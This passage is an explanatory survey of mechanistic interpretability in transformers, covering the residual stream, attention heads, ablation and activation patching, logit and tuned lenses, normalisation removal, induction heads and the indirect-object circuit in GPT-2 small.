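# Transformers as mechanistic computation, and where the analogy fails

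## What a transformer does, and what it would mean to read it as a computation

A transformer is a neural network design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017, originally for machine translation. Nearly all large language models now use a version of it, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes text as input and gives a score to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but nobody writes down how the finished network should arrive at its scores. Training determines that by adjusting billions of numbers to improve the predictions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers do. Some of its researchers think one can read a trained transformer as an algorithm, roughly as a programmer reads source code. How plausible this claim is depends largely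 on how one interprets it.

### One sentence through the model

Take the unfinished sentence "The Colosseum is in", and a GPT-style model that should continue it with "Rome". GPT-style means that the model produces text from left to right, one token at a time. (The original transformer had a separate part for encoding the sentence to translate.)

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. "Colosseum" might be split into two or three fragments, but this example treats it as one token, for a total of four. An embedding matrix then supplies a vector for each token. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues give the width of these vectors as hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones (*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021). For the rest of the forward pass, which is one run of the model from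 input tokens to scores, the model keeps one running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

The four vectors go through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. A standard layer has two sub-layers, an attention block and then a feed-forward block, and each adds its output to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the layer as

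h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

where h stands for the vectors at all positions and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is another name for the feed-forward block. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vectors before each sub-layer.

Attention is the only step at which information passes between positions. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To set how much position i takes from position j, the head computes the dot product of i's query and j's key, then divides it by the square root of the head's width (often 64 or 128). A softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head sums the values using these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the result back to the full width of the stream. Each position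 draws only on itself and earlier positions.

In the example, the vector at "in" initially contains no information about the words before it, so any information about the Colosseum that affects the answer has to get there through attention. Elhage and colleagues discuss the limiting case of a transformer with no layers, which has no attention and can at best learn which token tends to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

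The feed-forward block applies the same function, W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, to the vector h at each position separately. W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its width. A simple nonlinear function σ then acts on each entry (the original transformer used ReLU, which sets negative entries to zero), and W₂ brings the result back to the old width. The entries of the expanded vector are the neurons. Among newer models, Llama 3 uses a gated version of this block, and DeepSeek-V3 divides it into many "experts", only some of which run for a given token.

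After the last layer, only the vector at the final position matters for the next token. In their course notes *Formulation*, Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) describe how an unembedding matrix turns that vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If the model has worked correctly, "Rome" has the highest probability, the software appends it to the text, and the next forward pass begins.

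The matrices and bias vectors in this description are the model's parameters. Training fixes them, so they are the same for every input. Everything the model computes from a given text is an activation, including the stream vectors, the neuron values, and the logits. Attention weights are also activations, although people often call the parameters "weights". A head computes how much "in" takes from "Colosseum" afresh for each sentence, using fixed query and key matrices. A recorded activation is therefore evidence about one input, whereas the parameters determine what the model does on every input, including untested ones.

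### Three claims of different strength

When people call a transformer a computation, they may mean only that it computes a function. With its parameters fixed, the model assigns one set of logits to each text. This is trivially true, and it also holds for a lookup table or a network with random parameters, so it gives no information about how the transformer produces those logits.

A stronger claim is that the parts of the model have stable roles, so that a given head, neuron or direction in activation space does the same job whenever it is active. In *Zoom In*, an influential study of the image classifier InceptionV1, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found neurons that respond to curves of a particular orientation. Images they optimised to excite such a neuron showed curves. As they rotated a curve, the neuron gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation began to fire.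 They also set weights by hand to detect curves, and the result behaved much like the original neurons.

The same network contains a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 relations. Olah and colleagues therefore assigned roles to directions, which are combinations of neurons, and treated the single neuron as a convenient special case. That may be right, but it makes the claim harder to refute, because a researcher who finds no stable role for a neuron can always keep looking for a direction that has one. Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and reported that the field was divided over whether meaningful features exist.

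The most ambitious claim is that the model's behaviour follows an algorithm short enough for a person to read. This could be false even if every part of the model has a stable role, since an algorithm with a million parts could be too long to read. Olah and colleagues thought one could "literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights", but they were writing about small pieces of a vision model, often with fewer than a dozen features.

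The evidence for language models is less complete. Researchers look for circuits, which are subsets of a model's parts and connections that they think produce a behaviour. Barez and colleagues report that most methods for finding circuits explain how the model produces one particular token, and that behaviour which unfolds over many tokens remains hard to summarise. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of a behaviour's variance, but they cite no study for the figure. They add that some computations may have no faithful description in human language. So the dispute is about whether a model's parts have stable roles and whether they carry out a short algorithm, and someone can reasonably accept the first claim and doubt the second.

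### The comparison with a compiled program

Much of the appeal of the readable algorithm comes from a comparison with software. A compiler translates source code into a binary, which consists of machine instructions without comments or helpful variable names, and reverse engineers try to recover readable code from it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the comparison to Chris Olah, who likened networks to functional programs in 2015 and later coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". Elhage and colleagues used the comparison to define the field as an attempt to reverse-engineer a transformer's computations, as a programmer might turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah (2022) compares the parameters to the binary, the architecture to the processor or virtual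 machine that runs it, the activations to memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable.

Olah's main reason for taking this seriously is the size of the input space. Nobody can understand a function over a very large space by going through the inputs, because the volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Programmers avoid this problem because code describes the behaviour in finite form, and a network's parameters are also a finite description. Olah is not deterred by hundreds of billions of parameters, because people have often eventually managed to understand compiled operating systems.

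The argument establishes less than it may seem to, though. A network's parameters already describe it completely, but hardly anyone can learn anything from them in raw form. Olah says a binary is intelligible because its memory can be divided into variables that make sense one at a time, so the comparison holds only if a network's activations can be divided in a similar way, which is again the claim about stable roles. He also doesn't promise a short result, and expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

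Olah also described a difference between the two cases in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. Software developers write source code and then compile it into a binary, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the parameters, without anything like source code in between. Olah still thinks the analogy is deep. But researchers studying a trained network cannot assume that a readable version of it ever existed, as reverse engineers usually can with a binary.

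### What "mechanistic" means

The label "mechanistic" does not reveal which of these claims a researcher is making. Olah coined the term to set the study of circuits apart from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output. Since then it has drifted, and Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- In the narrow technical use, research is mechanistic if it finds causal mechanisms inside the network that explain some or all of the step from input to output. A few researchers demand a complete causal path from one end to the other, which most early work in the field does not provide.
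- In the broad technical use, any study of a model's activations or parameters counts.
- The narrow cultural use picks out work by a particular community, many of whose members came to the subject through worries about AI risk and published on blogs and forums.
- The broad cultural use covers all interpretability research on AI, above all on language models.

Part of the dispute is about credit. Researchers in natural language processing had been studying the insides of language models since about 2016, some of them with causal experiments, and when the circuits researchers moved from vision to language in 2021, they often reinvented these methods. It was also never clear what counted as mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Neel Nanda's popular 2022 guide classed a technique as mechanistic but not the paper to which he attributed it. Definitions still vary, even within a single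 work. Barez and colleagues define the field in one passage as examining a model's internal computations, which is the broad technical use, and in another as trying to understand them causally.

Whether a model follows an algorithm is a causal question. A pattern in the activations may be a by-product that nothing later in the network depends on, so researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

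### Ablation and activation patching

The simplest way to change an activation is to remove it. In an ablation, the researcher overwrites a part's output with zeros, or with its average over many texts, and checks whether the model still shows the behaviour. If it doesn't, the part was necessary for that behaviour, at least on the inputs tested.

Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how a model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". They found attention heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence and called them name movers. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report that when one ablates a name mover, a backup head that normally does not do this task takes over. The backup usually compensates only partially. In one case they cite, it made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, leaving a drop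 of 0.3. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that a part does not matter, although a clear drop is good evidence that it does. Replacing a part's output with zeros is also a problem because zero has no special meaning in a network and may put later layers into a state that no real text produces.

Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a run on another input. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the output of each feed-forward block. The researcher then runs "The Colosseum is in", replaces one block's output with the saved output from the same block, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". This is repeated for every block. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift points to parts that process information about the landmark. Parts that represent only that the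 sentence is in English, or that it states a location, have much the same activations in both runs, so patching them has little effect. To find the parts that track the language, one would patch from an Italian version of the sentence.

What a patch can show depends on its direction. Suppose "Rome" is the behaviour to explain. Putting Louvre activations into the Colosseum run, which researchers call noising, tests whether the original activations were necessary for "Rome". Putting Colosseum activations into the Louvre run, or denoising, tests whether they are sufficient to bring "Rome" back. These tests can disagree. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a component C whose output depends on two others, A and B:

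| How C depends on A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | no effect | breaks the behaviour |
| C needs either (OR) | restores the behaviour | no effect |

Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head's output resembles the AND case, and a head with a backup resembles the OR case. A researcher who patches in only one direction will therefore miss some of the parts.

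A part that is sufficient to restore the answer may also depend on earlier parts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron turns the pair into "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because its saved value already includes the head's contribution, so the test does not reveal the head's role.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a patching experiment shows that changing a part shifts the output on average over the tested prompts, but not that the part is the only route to the behaviour. They treat necessity as a claim about what would have happened on one particular input, and establishing it requires a model of what else stays fixed. They do count testing in both directions as a practical step towards establishing necessity.

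The point about uniqueness seems right, and backup heads illustrate it. The point about necessity looks weaker for neural networks than for most things scientists study, because anyone can rerun the same prompt with the part removed. The experimenter still has to choose what value to put in the part's place and whether to let later parts react to the change. Where there are backup heads, these choices can determine the result.

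Joshi and colleagues also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers. Roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports, for example when a paper refers to "the" circuit after a successful patch. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary for this and do not conclude that the findings are wrong.

One response is to ask for several kinds of evidence at once. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. Patching and ablation establish that certain parts matter, and held-out examples help show whether those parts matter in the same way on new inputs. The replacement test bears most directly on the short algorithm, because it requires writing down the simpler procedure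 and checking that it produces the same behaviour, much as Olah and colleagues did with their hand-set curve detectors.

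## The residual stream as a shared memory

To explain how one part of a transformer affects the answer, a researcher has to know how its output reaches the logits. Only the sub-layers' additions change the residual stream, so at any token position the final state of a model with L layers is

x = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a_L + m_L

Here e is the token's embedding, a₁ is the output of the first attention block at that position, and m₁ is the output of the first feed-forward block. The attention terms split further, because a block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs. The equation is exact for models that normalise only what a sub-layer reads, which is the usual design. (The original transformer normalised the stream itself after every sub-layer, so the equation fails there.)

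Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. They also compare its dimensions to memory, since a vector stays in the sum once a layer has added it. Layer 30 can use what layer 2 wrote even if the 27 layers in between did nothing with it. The comparison is loose because a program can overwrite a memory cell, but a layer can only add to the stream, so it has to erase a vector by adding its negative.

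### Splitting a logit into contributions

The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary, the token's output direction. Ignoring normalisation for now, a token's logit is the dot product of x with that direction. The dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, so each term in the equation adds a separate amount to the logit. Direct logit attribution calculates these amounts.

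Take a tiny model with a stream of width four, one head and one feed-forward layer, and suppose that the output direction for "Rome" is (0, 1, 1, 0):

| Part | Vector it adds | Contribution to the logit for "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Attention head | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 |
| Feed-forward layer | (0, 0, −1, 0) | −1 |
| Final state | (1, 2, −1, 0) | 1 |

The head raises the logit for "Rome" and the feed-forward layer lowers it. In a real model the list has hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

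These numbers cover only direct effects. The feed-forward layer computed its vector from a stream that already contained the head's output. It may have written −1 only because the head had written 2, in which case the head's total effect is smaller than 2. A head can also contribute nothing along the "Rome" direction and still supply information that a later layer uses. Direct logit attribution identifies the parts that write the answer, but finding the earlier parts they depend on requires another method.

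### Virtual weights and subspaces

The same algebra connects layers to each other. A sub-layer writes to the stream by multiplying its internal activations by an output matrix W_O, and a later sub-layer reads by multiplying the stream by an input matrix W_I. The later sub-layer receives W_I W_O times the earlier one's activations, plus whatever it reads from everything else in the stream. Elhage and colleagues call the product W_I W_O virtual weights. The model doesn't store this matrix, but the two sub-layers interact as if it did, however many layers separate them.

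Suppose a neuron in the tiny model's feed-forward layer has input weights (0, 0.5, 0, 0). It receives 0.5 × 2 = 1 from the head and nothing from the embedding. Virtual weights depend only on the parameters, so they are the same for every input, apart from the scaling that normalisation introduces.

That neuron reads only one of the four dimensions, so a component that writes only to the other three cannot affect it directly. Real layers can keep information separate in a similar way. An attention head's vectors have far fewer dimensions than the stream, so two heads can write to subspaces that do not overlap, and a later layer can read one and ignore the other. Elhage and colleagues also found that in larger models the token embeddings and output directions mostly occupy a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for other information.

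The stream still has too few dimensions for each neuron to have its own. A feed-forward layer is typically four times as wide as the stream, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions 100 to 1, and the later layers contain as many again. Their outputs must therefore overlap, a problem that comes up again with superposition. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of the model free up space. Certain neurons have output weights that point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract roughly the pattern that activates them. Elhage and colleagues were cautious about this reading, since such neurons may delete information only under certain conditions.

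### What normalisation does to the sum

So far the logits have been exact sums, but a real model normalises the final state before the unembedding. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average squared entry). LayerNorm, which GPT-2 uses, first subtracts the average entry from each entry. Both then apply learned scaling factors, which one can merge into the next matrix.

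The tiny model's final state, (1, 2, −1, 0), has a root mean square of √(6/4), or about 1.22, and dividing by it lowers the logit for "Rome" from 1 to 0.82. Removing the feed-forward layer's vector changes the state to (1, 2, 0, 0), which has a root mean square of 1.12, so the logit rises by 0.97 to 2/1.12 = 1.79. Direct logit attribution keeps the scale at 1.22 and predicts a rise of only 1/1.22 = 0.82. This leaves out the increase in the head's share from 1.63 to 1.79, which occurs because the shorter state has a smaller root mean square.

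The embedding has no component along the "Rome" direction, so its attribution is zero. Removing it still raises the logit from 0.82 to 0.89, because every part of the sum affects every logit through the scale.

The error is large in practice. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two calculations for every attention head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 text sequences. They measured each head's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final state, recomputing the normalisation and recording the change in the correct token's logit. Attribution at a fixed scale differed from the direct effect by 49% of the effect's average size, with a confidence interval from 30% to 66%.

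Elhage and colleagues had a partial answer. Subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, so only the division by the scale depends on the input, and at a given position it multiplies all terms by the same number. So within one forward pass, the head in the example does contribute twice as much as the feed-forward layer, with the opposite sign. This answer fails when a researcher wants to know what would happen without the layer, which is usually the goal. Paths through different layers are also hard to compare, because each layer applies its own scale.

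Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation by replacing its varying scale with a constant, the average scale over many tokens, which made the whole operation linear. Replacing every normalisation at once damaged the model irreparably. When they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each step, it recovered, in all four sizes of GPT-2 from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. On the web text used for training, the largest model's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was 2.51, against 2.48 for a copy with the same extra training and its normalisation intact. For the smallest model, it was 3.08 against 3.01. In the altered GPT-2 Small, the attribution error fell from 49% to zero, as it must when the operation is linear.

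Two newer experiments had similar results. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, phased out normalisation while training models of 1 to 30 million parameters on simple stories. Removing it everywhere except before the unembedding raised the loss by about 0.7–1.5%. The last normalisation was harder to remove, because without it a model that already gives the right token the highest logit can lower its loss just by scaling up all its logits. A penalty on the size of the final state limited this. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) replaced all 25 normalisations in a GPT-2-scale model with a modified form of attention, and the loss rose by 0.0087.

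None of these models has more than 1.5 billion parameters, and a small average loss on one dataset does not rule out large failures on another. On The Pile, a broader text collection, the largest altered GPT-2 had a mean loss of 130, against 2.47 for its control. A handful of sequences caused this, and the altered model's median loss was close to that of the original model. Longer training did not close the small remaining gap in loss on ordinary text.

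The altered models were also overconfident. Some neurons in GPT-2's last feed-forward layer affect all logits about equally and appear to regulate the model's confidence through the normalisation scale, much as the embedding does in the example. When Baroni and colleagues held three of these neurons at their average value, GPT-2 Medium's predictions got worse but the altered model's did not, so the original uses a mechanism that the altered model lacks. The experiments show that a transformer can predict text nearly as well with an exactly additive output, but attribution is still not exact for the models people actually use. Baroni and colleagues advise caution in treating the altered models as stand-ins for the originals.

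Normalisation was not the only obstacle either. Attribution patching, a fast linear estimate of activation patching's results, was no more accurate in the altered model, although researchers had blamed normalisation for the method's errors.

### Reading a prediction before the last layer

Because every layer adds to the same vector, one can read a prediction from the partial sum at any layer. The logit lens does this by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to an intermediate state, as if all later layers had added zero. In the tiny model, the lens gives "Rome" a logit of 1.79 after the head and 0.82 after the feed-forward layer. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 and found that GPT-2's predictions move fairly steadily towards the final one. This suggested that a transformer forms a rough prediction early and later layers refine it.

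Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for several other model families. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction was often the token the model had just received. They also measured the lens's bias, meaning its systematic preference for some tokens over others relative to the model's final output. This bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of the Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits.

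Treating the later layers' contribution as zero can bias the logit lens, because those layers may add much the same vector on every text, and the unembedding then relies on that vector. Layers may also represent the same information in different directions. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed the tuned lens, which replaces each layer's state h with Ah + b before the final normalisation and unembedding. They trained a matrix A and a vector b for each layer to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction, and left the model itself unchanged. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every model they tried, up to 20 billion parameters.

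A fitted lens might pick up patterns that the model never uses. To test this, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens's output at layer 18 of a small Pythia model, then erased each from the stream and measured the change in the model's output. Directions with larger effects on the lens tended to have larger effects on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They found none that strongly affected the lens but barely affected the model. Directions with little effect on the lens did have a small effect on the model.

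The lens showed that when a prompt contained worked examples with wrong answers, three models did better on a sentence-comparison task at an intermediate layer than at the last one, where they fell to chance. Belrose and colleagues also used the sequence of intermediate predictions to detect prompt injections, in which an attacker's text tells the model to ignore its instructions. Detection was nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, but a simpler detector, based on the activations of one middle layer, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

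The tuned lens can also mislead, because it is trained to predict the model's final output. A state that contains only "Italian landmark" might decode to "Rome" because the two often occur together, even if no layer has looked up the city yet. The lens shows what a linear map can predict from the state, but not whether the model has already reached an answer or how the later layers get there. Elhage and colleagues prefer to study the separate terms that add up to the stream, since the stream at any one layer mixes information used by different later components.

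### Whether addition makes the stream linear

Elhage and colleagues said that the stream has a "deeply linear structure". A critical note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, asks what it is linear in. The final state is a linear combination of the layers' outputs, with every coefficient equal to 1, but those outputs are nonlinear functions of the stream. If a researcher adds a vector v at layer 10, the state at layer 20 doesn't just change by v, because every layer in between now reads a different stream and writes something different. The note adds that a network without residual connections is linear in the same sense, with a coefficient of 1 for the last layer's output and 0 for all the others.

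The first half of this objection seems right and has some experimental support. In *Transformer Dynamics*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2025) moved the stream of Llama 3.1 8B to different places in a low-dimensional projection and followed it through the next 12 sub-layers. After a disturbance at one of the early layers they tested, the stream tended to move back towards its old position. After disturbances at later layers, it also moved systematically, but not back to its old position. They call the result preliminary, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that an added vector just stays in place.

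The comparison with other networks is less convincing. In a network without residual connections, an early layer can affect the output only through all the layers after it. In a transformer, the early layer's vector also reaches the unembedding directly, and direct logit attribution and virtual weights describe this route. The decomposition is a real property of the architecture, but it reveals little about indirect effects, which may be larger. The note accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes behaviour in useful ways, but argues that each method should be justified by its experimental results rather than by the architecture. This is good advice, given the evidence from the logit lens.

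### Preferred axes and growing vectors

In theory, the coordinate axes of the stream have no special meaning. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's logits unchanged. In the tiny example, turning the second and third axes by 45 degrees changes the vectors' entries but not their lengths or dot products. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the stream has no privileged basis, so a researcher has no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything by itself.

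Trained models do not fully respect this symmetry. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 introduces two outlier dimensions with so much variance that they dominate any comparison between layers. Once they excluded these two, the states changed smoothly with depth. Earlier research on other transformers found that removing even one such dimension can badly damage performance. One possible cause of the outliers is training with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each parameter separately and so treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions, even though the architecture does not.

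Fernando and Guitchounts report that in Llama 3.1 8B, most of the stream's 4,096 coordinates keep their sign from layer to layer, and correlations between successive sub-layers are above 0.8 even early in the network. This may be less surprising than they suggest for a space without preferred axes. If each layer adds a vector that is small compared with the stream, the value along almost any direction will change slowly, and a rotated set of axes would show much the same continuity. The outlier dimensions are better evidence that particular axes matter, because the variance is concentrated on them.

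The entries of the stream also grow in size. Fernando and Guitchounts found that most entries had low values in the early layers and grew steadily, with the fastest change in the last third of the network. The first token can be an extreme case. In GPT-2 Medium, Baroni and colleagues saw the length of its vector jump from about 500 to 3,600 around layer 3, far above the other positions. In the version without normalisation, the length stayed between about 300 and 500.

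The stream's growth matters because each sub-layer reads a normalised version of it. Suppose an early layer writes a vector of length 1 when the stream has length 10. If the stream later reaches length 40, the vector is still in the sum, but its length relative to the stream has fallen from 1/10 to 1/40. Information in the stream persists, as in a memory, but it also fades unless some layer writes it again. This fading may be useful to the model, because writing a larger vector on top of an old one is easier than deleting it. To delete a vector, a layer would have to add its exact negative, and the normalised input does not directly show how large the vector is.

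### Skipping layers

Because layers only add to the stream, a researcher can delete one from a trained model and still run the rest. The next layer gets a vector of the right width, with one term missing from the sum. Many studies have tried to predict which layers a model can do without by computing the cosine similarity between each layer's input and output. They treat a layer as unimportant if it barely changes the vector's direction.

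In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) tested whether a layer's effect on the stream's direction predicts its effect on accuracy. They deleted layers one at a time and measured accuracy on ten datasets. Layer 16 of the OLMo model barely changes the stream's direction, but deleting it cut accuracy by 66% on average. Across the models' middle layers, the cosine score, which measures the change in direction, correlated moderately with the change in accuracy in Pythia (−0.46) and weakly in Mistral (−0.23) and OLMo (−0.15).

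They also proved that the mismatch can be arbitrarily large. For any dataset without duplicate inputs, one can construct a transformer that answers everything correctly and contains a layer that has an arbitrarily small effect on the stream's direction, but whose removal makes every answer wrong. This happens because later layers amplify the small change. Direct logit attribution can lead to a related mistake, since it would attribute almost none of the output to such a layer.

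Which layers matter also depends on the task. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems and by about 1% on a set of programming instructions. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on the mathematics set by about 25% and lowered it by about 6% on the programming set. But when Hinostroza and colleagues chose which layers to delete by their measured effect on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, Llama 3 8B stayed above 75% accuracy with 22% of its layers removed.

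This partly fits the picture of a shared memory. Most middle layers can be removed and the rest can still read the stream, which would be hard to explain if each layer used a format that only the next one could interpret. It fits less well with the idea of a program whose steps must all run in order. But some steps, such as OLMo's layer 16, are close to indispensable, and they can't be identified by the size of what they write.

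### Designs without a single running sum

Some newer architectures replace the plain sum. Hyper-connections keep several copies of the stream, mix them to form the input of each sub-layer, and add the output back to each copy with a separate weight. Another approach applies attention over depth, so that a layer's input is a weighted mixture of the outputs of all earlier layers, with weights that the model computes as it runs.

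In both designs, a layer still reads a weighted sum of vectors that earlier parts wrote, but the coefficients are no longer all 1. Direct logit attribution still works if one multiplies each contribution by its coefficient, and virtual weights need the same correction. This is a small complication when training fixes the coefficients, but when the model computes them from the text, they are activations, and a researcher has to record them for each input, as with attention weights. The memory also behaves differently, because a layer that applies attention over depth can exclude an old output by giving it a weight near zero, without any other layer having to cancel it.

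## Attention heads as operations that copy information between positions

Attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues showed that one product of a head's matrices controls where it reads and another controls what it copies.

Let x_i be the normalised stream vector at position i. The head gives each position j, up to and including i, the score

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j / √d

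where d is the head's width. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights,

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

where k runs over all positions up to i. The head then adds this vector to the stream at position i:

h_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j

The query and key matrices appear only in the product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K, which determines where the head reads. The value and output matrices appear only in the product W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what it writes. Researchers call these the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. "Copying" describes the output-value circuit only loosely, because W_OV can transform what the head reads. For example, a head that attends to "Colosseum" might write a vector that raises the logit for "Rome".

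An attention head is linear when its attention weights are fixed. Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model once to record its attention patterns, then running it again with those patterns frozen. If we ignore normalisation, the logits of an attention-only transformer in the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

The attention pattern depends nonlinearly on the input vectors. Suppose a head can read from three positions with scores 2, 0 and 0, so the weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If these weights are frozen, doubling the first input vector doubles what the head copies from it, from 0.79 to 1.57 times W_OV x₁. In the real head, the doubling also raises the score to 4 and the weight to 0.96, so the head copies 1.93 times W_OV x₁. The other two weights fall to 0.02, although the inputs at those positions have not changed.

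The split also limits what one head can do. In a model with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layer, a head might raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The attention weight depends on "keep" and the current word, but the copied vector depends only on "keep". The head must therefore also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in trained one-layer models. Most heads in these models did simple copying, where attending to a token raises that token's logit. By one measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model did this.

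### Induction heads

Two heads in different layers can do something more useful. Suppose a text contains A B … A, where A and B are any two tokens. The heads predict that B will follow again:

1. At the position of B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the previous position and writes "the token before this one was A" into B's stream.
2. At the second A, a head in a later layer forms a query from "the current token is A". This query matches the key at B, because that key now includes the mark.
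3. The later head copies B's identity to the current position and raises the logit for B.

An induction head's keys depend on what a head in an earlier layer wrote, which Elhage and colleagues call K-composition. An earlier head can also change a later head's queries or values. In a one-layer model, a token's key contains no information about the token before it, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in two-layer models but not in one-layer ones. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The parameters fit this account, since the query-key circuit favoured identical tokens and the output-value circuit copied them. This is good evidence that the heads carry out a short algorithm, although only in a very small model.

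*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposes that induction heads, including ones that match similar rather than identical tokens, account for most in-context learning in large models. In-context learning here means that a model predicts later tokens better because it has more preceding text to use. The paper measures it as the difference in loss between the 500th and the 50th token.

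Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers over the course of training and ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short period early in training, and most of the in-context learning appeared in the same period. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, in-context learning also improved earlier or later. In small models, removing the heads at test time greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers acknowledged that something else that develops at the same time could be responsible.

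Later experiments extended the causal evidence to somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from three models as they learned to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect, so the damage did not come merely from setting outputs to zero. But one would expect induction heads to matter for this task, so the result does not show that they account for most in-context learning in ordinary text.

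In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) also found the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues had proposed. They examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's production models. Heads in early layers often matched identical tokens, while some in middle layers matched words across languages, antonyms, or the first items of two lists. One head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". Its query-key circuit matched the vowel sound, and its output-value circuit copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

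### The indirect-object circuit

Induction heads have a different role in the circuit that contains the name movers. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found this circuit in GPT-2 small and described it in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A typical prompt was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. They generated the prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

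Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small scored "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. It gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, since it can also continue with words such as "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model and task, presumably under a stricter rule for what counts as correct.

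A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Wang and colleagues proposed that 26 of the model's 144 heads carry out this algorithm, in seven classes:

| Class | Position in the example | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | copy information about the first "John" from the position before |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and signal a repetition |
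| Induction heads | second "John" | attend to "went" and signal the same repetition |
| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
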